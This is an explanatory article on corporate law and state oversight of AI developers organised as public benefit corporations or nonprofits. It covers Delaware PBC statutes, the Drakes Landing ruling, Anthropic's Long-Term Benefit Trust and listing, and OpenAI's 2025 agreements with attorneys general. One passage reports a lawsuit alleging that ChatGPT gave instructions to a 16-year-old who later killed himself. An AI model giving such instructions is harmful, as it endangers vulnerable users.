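# State certification that AI developers deliver their stated public benefit

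## What the law asks of companies with a public purpose

Several of the largest artificial intelligence developers promise to benefit humanity in their charters, the documents that legally create them. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, undertakes in its charter, or certificate of incorporation, "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". The charter of OpenAI Group PBC, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar mission, to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Both texts appear in CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, a Reuters guide from September 2026.

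Under state certification, a public body, or someone it authorises, would formally decide whether a company that says it exists to benefit humanity had met a set standard of public benefit. No state does this for AI developers today. California came close in December 2025, when a ballot initiative proposed a commission to approve AI companies' plans for public benefit, but its backers withdrew it in February 2026. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had agreed terms with OpenAI for a change in its structure. Both episodes grew out of ordinary company law, which already gives some people the right to check whether an organisation keeps such a promise. Who has that right depends on the type of organisation.

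### Three legal forms

An ordinary corporation belongs to its shareholders, who put in money, elect the directors and take the profits through dividends or a rise in the share price. The directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of care (making informed decisions) and loyalty (putting the company's interests ahead of their own). They owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, and the purpose of the duties is the shareholders' gain. In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery, the main American court for company disputes, ruled that directors of traditional corporations act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization" (quoted in Stavros Gadinis's 2026 Fortune commentary, *Berkeley Law professor*).

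An ordinary corporation can still announce noble aims. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but the words had no legal force, according to an Associated Press story that Boston 25 News ran as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. In the same story, Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how directors' duty to shareholders can limit their choices. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, his offer was so far above what their advisers said the company was worth that rejecting it would have breached their duties. This follows from the Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 Delaware case, which requires directors who sell control of a company to seek the best price for its shareholders.

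A nonprofit can charge for its work, pay salaries and end the year with a surplus, but it cannot distribute that surplus to owners. In Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*, Jens Dammann, who teaches corporate law at the University of Texas, describes this "non-distribution constraint" as the key characteristic of a nonprofit. California requires a charity's founding articles to state that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". California Corporate & Securities Law's *Must a Nonprofit Abnegate Private Gain* notes that other kinds of California nonprofit lack this wording.

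A nonprofit has no shareholders, but its directors still owe duties of care and loyalty to the organisation and its purpose. According to Runquist's *Duties and Liabilities of Directors of Nonprofits* (2014), a legal guide, a charity's directors must know its purposes and see that it properly pursues them. They answer to its members and also to the tax authorities and the attorney general, who look after the public's interest in the charity.

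A nonprofit can own a business that does pay investors. From 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a for-profit arm whose investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. OpenAI later argued that investors at the scale it needed wanted conventional shares, and that argument led to the restructuring of October 2025.

The third form, the public benefit corporation (PBC), is a for-profit company. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the company names at least one public benefit in its charter. Its directors must then balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. A PBC may pay its owners as much profit as any other company, whatever its charter promises, whereas a nonprofit must keep its surplus for its purpose.

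Under the Delaware Code, the benefit provisions do not give a PBC's directors any duty to the people the benefit is supposed to reach. The directors still owe their fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders, but the PBC form changes what they must weigh in carrying out those duties.

The first court ruling on this came on 29 July 2026, thirteen years after Delaware created the form. In *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a private PBC short of capital had borrowed from two of its existing investors, on terms that could raise their holding from about 25 percent of the company to nearly 85 percent. Other stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated the loan, and the court dismissed the claims. As Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, the court reasoned that PBC directors who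 sell control have to balance all three interests, so their duty cannot simply be to get the best price. In *Court of Chancery Holds "Revlon Duties" Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026), another law firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, interprets the decision as applying beyond sales and freeing PBC directors from any single obligation to maximise stockholder value.

The ruling in *Drakes Landing* protects the board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) that wants to put its mission first. But the plaintiffs were investors complaining about price, and the ruling addresses what PBC directors may decline to do for shareholders much more than what they must do for anyone else.

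### Why attorneys general watch charities and not PBCs

A shareholder who thinks the directors have damaged the company has money at stake and can sue. A charity has no shareholders, and the people it serves are often too many, or too loosely defined, to go to court themselves. The law therefore gives the job of suing to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who acts for the public. The public also has money at stake. The California Attorney General's *Guide for Charities* points out that state and federal tax laws encourage charitable gifts, so taxpayers carry part of the cost.

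The California Attorney General supervises charities through lawyers and auditors who investigate them and bring enforcement actions. A nonprofit must give the office 20 days' notice before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets. A charity that wants to dissolve must go to the Attorney General or a court before it disposes of its assets.

Neither reason applies well to a for-profit PBC. It has investors who can sue, and it is not funded by tax-deductible gifts, so legislatures left enforcement to insiders. In Delaware, only stockholders above a minimum holding may sue over the balance that directors strike. California has a comparable for-profit form, and *Section 14623* of the California Corporations Code allows only the following to sue over its public purpose: the company itself, a shareholder, a director, the owners of at least 5 percent of a parent company, and anyone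 else the company names in its articles or bylaws. The attorney general is not on the list. A successful plaintiff cannot win money damages from the company for its failure to create the benefit.

Directors must balance three things, and investors have an obvious interest in only one of them, the financial return. The benefit to everyone else earns them nothing as investors. Some may have bought shares because they believe in the mission, and Delaware law lets several shareholders pool their holdings to reach the minimum needed to sue. Still, enforcing the public part of the directors' duty depends on such shareholders existing and being willing to pay for a lawsuit.

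Attorneys general can enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, against any business, but a fraud case does not test whether a company has delivered a public benefit. The California Attorney General also oversees individuals and organisations that hold charitable assets, meaning property that the law requires them to use for a charitable purpose and never for private gain. Because a charity had owned and controlled OpenAI's business, the attorneys general had a say when the business wanted a new structure. No charity owns or controls Anthropic, so they have had no similar opportunity there.

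### The names in California and Delaware

A "public benefit corporation" is a charity in California but a for-profit company with shareholders in Delaware, and even people who write about these companies for a living confuse the two meanings. Under *Section 5060* of the California Corporations Code, the phrase is short for "nonprofit public benefit corporation". California's for-profit form is the "benefit corporation", which the legislature created in 2011 through the bill *AB361*.

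B Lab, a nonprofit in Philadelphia, began by certifying businesses, known as B Corps, for their social and environmental practices. It then wanted something with the force of law and helped write a model statute for benefit corporations. Maryland was the first state to adopt the idea, in 2010. Delaware passed its own version in 2013, using the name "public benefit corporation" (PBC). "B Corp" remains B Lab's private label, so a company can carry it without being a benefit corporation or a PBC, and a PBC need not have it.

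A California benefit corporation must pursue a "general public benefit", which *Section 14601* of the Corporations Code defines as an overall effect on society and the environment that is both good and significant, judged by a third-party standard. *Section 14610* lets the company add specific benefits. Every year the company must report on how far it has promoted its benefit, and *Section 14630* requires it to post the report on its website, though it may leave out financial and proprietary information. A Delaware public benefit corporation needs only a specific benefit. It must report to its stockholders at least once every two years, using standards its board chooses, and it need not make the report public unless its charter or bylaws require it.

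Some good sources blur the difference between Delaware and California law. The business scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, says that a PBC must issue an annual benefit report to its shareholders and the public. That is close to the California rule, but OpenAI Group has a Delaware charter. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-033* (2026), the official review of the withdrawn initiative, uses Delaware's name for the for-profit form but defines its public benefit in words that resemble California's statute.

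The Delaware rules apply to OpenAI's two entities and Anthropic, which are all headquartered in California but chartered in Delaware. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the chartering state governs relations among a company, its directors and its shareholders. California's stricter reporting rules for benefit corporations therefore do not apply to these companies.

| Organisation | Legal form | Where its public purpose sits | Who can go to court over that purpose |
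|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit (Delaware) | In its charitable purpose | Attorneys general |
| OpenAI Group PBC | PBC (Delaware) | In its charter | Stockholders above a minimum holding |
| Anthropic PBC | PBC (Delaware), with a trust that elects directors | In its charter | Stockholders above a minimum holding |
| Alphabet, the parent of Google | Ordinary corporation | In company statements | No one |

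The first two rows are linked because the Foundation holds about 26 percent of OpenAI Group and, under the October 2025 terms, appoints every member of its board. At Anthropic, a Long-Term Benefit Trust guards the mission, and its trustees have no financial stake in the shares they vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the company's filing for its share sale, says that the trust will elect a majority of the board while the seven co-founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on certain other matters. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports, so anyone with a brokerage account can now become one of the stockholders in the last column. SpaceX absorbed Musk's xAI, the developer of Grok, before selling its own shares to the public in June 2026.

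It is unclear how much these legal requirements affect companies' behaviour. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and finds that their missions are remarkably similar but their legal structures are quite different. Lévesque concludes that all three put financial interests first when these conflict with their missions, because training and running AI systems costs so much that each has to keep investors happy. If that is right, a PBC charter is a weak predictor of what a company will do. It would still matter for oversight, because the legal form determines who may demand an explanation when the company falls short.

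### Four kinds of oversight

People who call for AI companies to be "held to their mission" can mean four rather different things.

Disclosure is the lightest requirement. The company reports on itself and readers draw their own conclusions. AI developers already disclose a fair amount. OpenAI Group and Anthropic must give their stockholders the statement due every two years. Since 1 January 2026, a California law has also required developers of the most capable "frontier" models to report on their systems' capabilities, intended uses, risks and safety incidents, and larger developers to publish safety frameworks every year. That law applies whatever the company's legal form, but it deals with danger, so a developer could comply fully without producing any public benefit.

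Disclosure can reveal changes in an organization's stated purpose. While reading the form that OpenAI's nonprofit files with the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, Ebrahim noticed that the word "safely" was gone from its mission statement. The form covering 2022 referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The form covering 2024 omitted both "safely" and the clause about financial return. The public could see the change because charities must file these forms and the agency publishes them.

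The company writes this account itself, which is a problem. In Delaware, the PBC's board sets the objectives, adopts the standards for measuring progress and then assesses its own success. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not even ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. Gadinis praises Anthropic's written rules and its openness in explaining its decisions, but considers the monitoring of its own failures the weak point. He lists corporate scandals, from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, in which insiders knew long before anyone outside did. But he expects Anthropic's stock market listing to bring out much more information, because investors will ask for it.

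Supervision of conduct goes further. An outside authority watches what the organisation does, can demand records, and can take it to court. Among AI developers with a public purpose, only OpenAI is supervised this way. The attorneys general supervise the Foundation as a charity, and the restructuring agreements extend some of their influence to the PBC. Under one term, a committee of the Foundation's board keeps its power to halt the release of a model on safety grounds. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI uses its charitable assets for their intended purpose. Ebrahim argues instead that OpenAI's board has abandoned its safety mission and that the two attorneys general let it happen. This dispute over how well the supervisors used their power could not arise at Anthropic, because no public official has a general power to supervise a PBC's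 pursuit of its benefit.

Under advance approval, a company must show a regulator its intentions and wait for an answer before acting. Charity law contains a narrow version in the notices and consents that the California Attorney General requires for certain transactions, but these concern what happens to assets, not the quality of plans. The withdrawn California initiative would have gone much further by having a seven-member commission approve or reject each covered company's benefit plan, which sets out how the company will deliver the benefit it promises. No AI developer now needs a state's approval for such a plan.

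Certification is a formal finding, made by someone other than the company, on whether the company's results meet a fixed standard. It differs from approval, since a regulator can approve a plan that the company then fails to carry out. No form of state certification exists for AI developers, and the law does not require a private substitute. According to CNA, the law requires no independent audit of whether a public benefit corporation (PBC) has complied with its mission. Delaware lets a PBC commit, in its charter or bylaws, to periodic certification by a third party of its choice. The best-known certificate, B Lab's, is based on a self-assessment and requires an annual fee. Gadinis reports that Anthropic is voluntarily working to develop an evaluator.

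## The view that directors and shareholders should judge

Delaware lets the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) decide what its public benefit requires, and only its stockholders can challenge them in court. Defenders of this arrangement need only believe that a court or a commission would decide worse, and there are fairly strong reasons to think so.

### The case for leaving it to the board

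An AI developer's charter does little to settle which decisions serve the public. Anthropic promises to develop advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. On the day Anthropic joined the stock market, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of losing his father to a disease that later became curable, and of how AI could speed up medicine. In the same message he pointed to misuse, economic disruption and the loss of human control, as Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Someone who gives more weight to the cures will want the next model out soon, while someone more concerned about the dangers will want the company to hold it back. Both can cite the charter, so an official who certified either position as the public benefit would be making a political choice that the charter leaves open.

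Courts routinely apply vague standards such as "reasonable care", but a very long line of decided cases guides them in applying that one, and there are no such cases on the long-term benefit of humanity.

Directors also know more than a state commission would. A board deciding whether to release a model can question the engineers, read unpublished test results and ask what a delay would cost. A commission that reviewed a plan once a year would mostly see what the company had chosen to write down. Delaware's judges already accept a version of this argument for business decisions in general. Even when they closely review a board's conduct, they do not overturn "reasonable, but debatable" choices that directors made in good faith, as Cook (2026) notes in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*, the July 2026 ruling on PBC directors.

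Investors know what they are buying, because the Delaware Code requires a PBC to declare its status in the heading of its charter, on every stock certificate and in every notice of a stockholders' meeting. Companies choose whether to adopt the form, and some have considered it and declined. The online marketplace Etsy said in 2017 that legal uncertainty was one of its reasons for not converting, according to CNA. Veeva Systems, a software company, sold shares to the public as a conventional corporation in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021, according to Boston 25 News.

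If stockholders knowingly accepted the mission, the state has no broken agreement to remedy. Requiring PBCs to be certified might even discourage AI developers from promising a public benefit, since they can run the same business as ordinary corporations without naming one.

### What the statute requires of directors

Section 362 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, the state's main company statute, requires the public benefit named in a charter to be a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on some category of people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. The section lists artistic, religious, scientific and technological effects among its examples. It sets no minimum size for the effect, and its definition seems to cover a company whose stated benefit is making its own product less dangerous.

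A company can also change its stated benefit. The software developer Willison (2026) compared Anthropic's charter documents and found that the 2021 version promised AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions have the present wording. It is unclear what, if anything, the change altered in practice. Under Delaware law the board proposes such an amendment and the stockholders vote on it, so the people who judge the company's performance also set the standard for it.

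Section 365 contains the three-way balancing duty but sets no weights or order of priority among the stockholders, the people affected and the named benefit. It also gives directors strong protection through a safe harbor. When a decision involves the balance, a director is treated as having fulfilled the fiduciary duties if the decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

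Each part of the safe harbor is easier to meet than it may sound. A disinterested director is one without a personal conflict, and section 365 provides that owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict. This is a large allowance at an AI developer whose founders hold fortunes in its stock. The statute does not define "informed", so Cook gave the word its ordinary meaning and drew on older cases, which require directors to gather the material information reasonably available to them. Cook added that directors of a PBC need this information about all three interests. Cook equated the last part with the old legal test for waste of company property, under which waste occurs only if a company gets nothing at all for what it gives.

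Suppose a board must choose between releasing a model now and spending three more months on safety tests, losing $5 billion in sales. The directors hear from the finance staff about the lost revenue, from the safety staff about who might come to harm, and from both about how each option fits the charter. Section 365 then protects either choice, even one that most people outside the board would think plainly wrong.

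Directors are also protected from personal loss. Delaware lets companies adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. An independent director who got the balance wrong would therefore rarely owe damages. The charter exception matters to the defenders' case because it lets a company impose stricter duties on its directors.

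Under Section 366, the biennial statement to stockholders must include the board's objectives, its standards, its assessment of its own success, and "objective factual information" based on those standards. This is more demanding than a mission statement, but a board that set itself easy objectives could still truthfully report complete success. The section sets no penalty for a late or missing statement and does not require a copy to be sent to any official.

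For outsiders, the lack of a duty to publish matters most. Willison could read the charter documents because Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained them from the State of Delaware and shared them online. The company does not file its biennial statement with the state, so an outsider may have to buy a share to read the company's account of how it has kept the charter's promise.

### Who can sue, in dollars

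Section 367 allows lawsuits over the balance only if the plaintiffs own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. For a company on a national stock exchange, the minimum is the lesser of 2 percent and shares with a market value of $2 million.

CNA presents the two figures as alternatives for any PBC, but the statute reserves the dollar figure for listed companies. The difference is large for the leading AI developers. Two percent of a private company worth $1.25 trillion is $25 billion of stock, but if the company lists its shares at the same value, the requirement falls to $2 million. The two tests give the same result at a market value of $100 million, and above that the dollar figure sets the requirement for listed companies.

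Anthropic has been on the right side of this line for small investors since it listed on 19 November 2026. It sold its Class A shares, the kind the public can buy, at $83 each. That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion on the shares then outstanding, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

| Company | Value | 2 percent of its stock | Smallest holding that permits a suit |
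|---|---|---|---|
| Private PBC | $1.25 trillion | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| The same PBC after listing | $1.25 trillion | $25 billion | $2 million |
| Anthropic at its offer price | About $1.1 trillion | About $22 billion | $2 million, or 24,097 shares |
| Small listed PBC | $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |

At the first day's opening price of $111.50, the number of Anthropic shares needed to sue drops to 17,938. A wealthy individual could hold that many, as could a thousand people with 18 shares each who agreed to sue together. If Anthropic had stayed private at the same value, shareholders would have needed $22 billion of stock to sue. Amazon and Google could each have met that threshold alone, since The Tech Portal reports that each held more than $100 billion of stock at the offer price. But Google is also a competitor, and neither company is an obvious advocate for the public's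 side of the balance.

Other limits still apply after a listing. A stockholder who sues on the company's behalf must generally have owned stock at the time of the decision in question, so an activist cannot buy in after a bad decision and then sue over it. The safe harbor applies to listed and private companies alike. But section 367 mentions only suits over the balancing requirement, so a stockholder who just wanted an overdue biennial statement might not need to meet the threshold.

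### The first lawsuit over the balance

*Drakes Landing*, the July 2026 case that freed PBC boards from the duty to get the best price in a sale, is also the best test so far of whether stockholders can hold directors to the balance. The company was MPower Financing, which lends to international students. Its loan agreements required it to have at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it was running short. Two of its investors, which also held nearly $109 million of its debt, offered new money. The day before the deadline, they added a term that would let them convert the debt into stock at $2.04 a share. The price in the company's last financing, in 2021, had been $15.50.

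The board handed the matter to three independent directors, who hired their own lawyers and a financial adviser and looked for a better offer. In March, holders of more than half of the stock wrote to the board to object and ask for a vote. The three directors approved the deal without a shareholder vote, at a slightly better price of $2.25.

The stockholders who sued owned nearly 30 percent of the common stock, far above the section 367 threshold, but they still lost on a motion to dismiss. At that stage, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach. Cook found that they would not. The plaintiffs had conceded that the directors were independent. Their complaint alleged a poor search for other offers, which concerned only the stockholders' money, and contained nothing about whether the directors had informed themselves about the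 students or the company's mission. The plaintiffs did not argue that the directors had failed to balance these interests until a later brief, which was too late for Cook to consider. He dismissed the case with prejudice, so they cannot bring it again.

This result is odd because investors who had lost money on a financing deal needed to allege that the board had neglected foreign students. Anyone with a purely financial grievance against a PBC now has a reason to study its public benefit, which Delaware's legislators presumably did not intend. The position of a stockholder who cares only about the mission is less clear. Cook wrote that plaintiffs must show a failure to gather information "as to the three interests", which might mean that evidence of neglecting the mission alone would also be insufficient.

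The decision is good news for defenders of the Delaware approach. Simmerman and colleagues conclude that a PBC board should have significant protection and flexibility if it is informed, has no conflicts and acts for a rational purpose. Cook also cites an article by Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, which explains that this flexibility lets a PBC board selling the company consider which bidder would be the most responsible steward. That freedom could matter a good deal for a company whose product might be dangerous in the wrong hands.

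The decision did not settle whether MPower's directors had struck a good balance, or any balance at all, so the only ruling on PBC directors' duties contains no example of a balance that a court would reject.

### Anthropic's trust and what it tells investors

In addition to relying on the statute, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which acts through a special class of shares, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a plan for the five trustees' portion of the board to grow over time to a majority. When the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke became a trustee, Anthropic described the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI.

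This arrangement addresses a weakness in the statute. Section 365 leaves the balance to the directors, and in an ordinary PBC investors choose the directors. At Anthropic, people who gain nothing from a higher share price choose some of the directors. Insiders still judge the balance, as this view holds they should.

The Trust elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors by itself, according to the fine print that Boston 25 News describes, though news reports usually say that its single Class T share elects four. The other stockholders elect three, and the founders' 50.1 percent of the votes decides those seats. The Trust nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie, but the board's nominating committee must consent before that person can take or lose the seat. The founders are expected to control the committee. Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on it, KSL reports,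 using an exemption from the Nasdaq rule that such committees be independent.

The Trust can be sure of three seats and the founders of three, and the last one needs the support of both. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, says in the Boston 25 News story that the trustees cannot decide what the company does from day to day, and that they may not be able to remove a majority of its directors if they disagree with them.

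The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He reads the share classes as letting the founders overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees side with them. Employees hold a separate class of stock that votes on special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The Trust would take charge once enough founders had left, but Mowshowitz expects that even then it would do more to promote good corporate governance than AI safety.

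Once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, the directors will divide into three groups that serve three-year terms, according to KSL, which makes a quick takeover of the board harder. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone not bound by the mission acquires the Trust's share. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, though section 365 would again let them decide what those provisions mean.

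A company must file a registration statement, Form S-1, describing its business and risks before it sells shares to the public. CNA reports that Anthropic told investors in its filing that the law protects its board from liability for informed and disinterested decisions that consider all three interests, and that the board might not resolve conflicts in the stockholders' favour. An early draft seen by Reuters warned that the company's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* adds that Anthropic said these decisions could lower the value of its Class A stock.

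These warnings support the argument from consent, since nobody who read them could claim to be surprised if the board put safety ahead of sales. But their main legal use is to protect Anthropic from disappointed investors, and they do not commit the company to decide any particular conflict in the public's favor.

Amodei's message on the day of the listing sounded more like a commitment. He wrote that Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems are safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Mowshowitz instead took the registration statement to mean that Anthropic is willing to host outside evaluators but will slow the most advanced AI development only if the whole industry does. Both could be true, because a company might delay a model of its own that it thought unsafe and still refuse to fall behind its rivals in general.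 The directors would have to say which of these situations they were in.

Directors and shareholders will make that judgment under some financial strain. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, and a year at that rate would not quite cover the $69.8 billion. The company also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it has plenty of room for now. But its supplier contracts set dates and amounts, which the charter's one sentence about humanity does not.

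### How well the defence holds up

Defenders can reasonably reply that the plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* brought a weak complaint. Delaware lets stockholders inspect a company's records before they sue, and Cook pointed out that these plaintiffs had not tried. Cook also left open the possibility that, when control of a PBC changes hands, courts will apply a tougher test than the one for waste and ask whether the directors' balancing fell within the range of reasonableness. A careful plaintiff with the right documents might get further, and Anthropic's listing has greatly increased the number of people who could try.

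The shortage of lawsuits does not prove that boards ignore their missions either. PBC directors may be doing the job properly, or stockholders may have sold their shares instead of suing. Lawsuits would also be rare if nobody was checking. The biennial statements could help to distinguish these explanations, but only if companies publish them and someone other than the board tests their claims.

The argument from consent weakens as a company grows. It works well for a private company whose few investors negotiated their terms. The Tech Portal notes that Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100, an index of the exchange's largest companies, after 15 trading days. If it joins, funds that track the index will have to buy the stock, and many savers will own a PBC without having thought about its legal form. The public's Class A shares cannot outvote the founders or the Trust, so most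 holders could act on their judgment only by selling their shares or by suing, which requires $2 million of stock.

Even the strongest stockholder rights would leave a gap. Courts defer to directors in an ordinary corporation partly because the stockholders, who lose money when directors make mistakes, can vote them out or sell their shares. When a PBC strikes the balance badly, the people harmed may own no stock, and under section 365 directors owe them no duty. Defenders can reply that this is deliberate, because no board could decide anything if everyone the company affects could sue, and a promise to benefit humanity would let anyone in the world do so.

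The argument that directors and shareholders should judge whether a company delivers its public benefit works well against letting everyone sue, but less well against letting a single public official sue on everyone's behalf, which is how the law has long handled charities.

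## The view that attorneys general should supervise

People who want attorneys general to judge whether AI developers serve the public argue that these officials are independent and already have the power to supervise charities. An attorney general can supervise a charity without owning shares, and gains nothing when the charity's business earns more. California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act makes the state's attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts, holding charities to their founding documents and protecting their assets. The Act also covers nonprofits chartered in other states if they do business or hold assets in California. The OpenAI Foundation is chartered in Delaware and headquartered in San Francisco, so both states can supervise it.

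OpenAI acknowledged California's supervisory power in October 2025, when it signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General's Office (2025). The recitals describe the Act and name the nonprofit as an organisation it covers. A recital carries much less weight than a court ruling, but OpenAI would find it awkward to deny the power later.

Delaware's attorney general has a similar role. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says the office represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The people a PBC promises to help have no such representative.

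Supporters of this view can also point out that when two attorneys general acted under ordinary charity law, one of the world's most valuable companies dropped a plan it had announced and accepted about 20 conditions on its replacement.

### From the 2024 plan to the 2025 agreements

Until 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit managed the business through its control of the for-profit arm. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new PBC run the business instead, with the nonprofit becoming a minority shareholder that funded work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a coalition critical of the change, explains that attorneys general can supervise the business only through the charity that controls it. If the charity had lost control, they would have had little to supervise beyond its grants.

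Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review on 9 October 2024, after reports that a conversion was coming. Her office hired independent lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to examine the terms, and worked with Bonta's office in California. In May 2025 OpenAI changed course and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC.

The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI credits nearly a year of talks with both offices for several changes. The attorneys general may not deserve all the credit, since each side had reasons to give this account and Elon Musk was also suing OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit origins. But few others could have blocked the plan so directly.

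The review also gave the attorneys general a say on other matters. In September 2025 Bonta and Jennings wrote jointly to OpenAI about chatbots and young people, according to 860 AM The Answer's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, had just sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had given him instructions. Later that month Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a talk with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Paragraph 12 of the memorandum mentions teenagers, but it commits OpenAI only to "continue" its measures to reduce risks to them.

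The California Attorney General's Office signed the memorandum on terms dated 27 October 2025. The next day, OpenAI completed the restructuring and Jennings announced her Statement of No Objection. In the office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta described a year-and-a-half investigation and listed OpenAI's staying in California among the concessions he said he had won.

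Not For Private Gain compared the old structure with the plan and the outcome:

| Question | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit control the business? | Yes, by managing it | No | It appoints the directors and approves safety and security decisions |
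| Can attorneys general oversee the business? | Yes, through the nonprofit | No | Yes, but only over the nonprofit's control powers and the agreed terms |
| Does the nonprofit govern artificial general intelligence? | Yes | No | No, beyond those same powers |
| Does OpenAI keep its promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to success, and help it instead? | Yes | Not by default | Yes |

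The attorneys general did well if the outcome is compared with the plan, but it is a loss compared with the old structure. Not For Private Gain makes both comparisons, calling the outcome a substantial improvement on the plan but still contrary to the charity's mission. It finds that the attorneys general oversee a narrower range of matters than before but may do more in practice, because they now have specific promises to enforce and regular meetings to attend.

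### How the California memorandum works

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N common stock. Under paragraph 2, as long as the Foundation holds these shares, only its board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow shares and the Foundation voted its 26 percent against removing a director, about 90 percent of the remaining votes would have to support the removal. A director who angered investors by putting the mission first would therefore be fairly safe, and the Foundation would choose any replacement.

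Paragraph 7 protects this control by requiring OpenAI Group to get the Foundation's written approval before it changes its stated mission or governance guidelines, sells the company or its material assets, issues more Class N shares, creates other shares that vote on directors, or amends its charter in ways that particularly harm the Class N holder. These rights limit what investors can do, but the Foundation's own board may still decide to give up the Class N shares under paragraph 2. Nearly all of that board's members also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

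Paragraph 8 departs furthest from ordinary PBC law. OpenAI Group's charter must remove the usual three-way balance for safety and security issues, where directors may consider only the mission and not the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest". In the earlier example of a board weighing three more months of tests against $5 billion in sales, the law would protect either choice at most PBCs, but OpenAI Group's directors may not weigh the $5 billion as a loss to stockholders.

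They could still release the model at once if they believed that early access would do more good than further tests. A director might also argue that the $5 billion would pay for research that serves the mission, which would bring the money back into the decision. The memorandum does not address that argument, and it does not define "safety and security issues" except to include everything the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) does. Not For Private Gain describes it as regrettable that the rule does not expressly cover other areas where money and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

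The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board. Under paragraph 9, a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The SSC's authority comes from a board resolution of September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. Paragraph 10 bars the SSC's chair from OpenAI Group's board but lets the chair attend all of its meetings and receive the same information as its members. The chair is Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

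Paragraph 11 lets the SSC demand safety measures, including halting a release, even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. No attorney general can order such a halt under the memorandum. An attorney general supervises the Foundation's directors, whose committee supervises OpenAI Group, and could in principle sue if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

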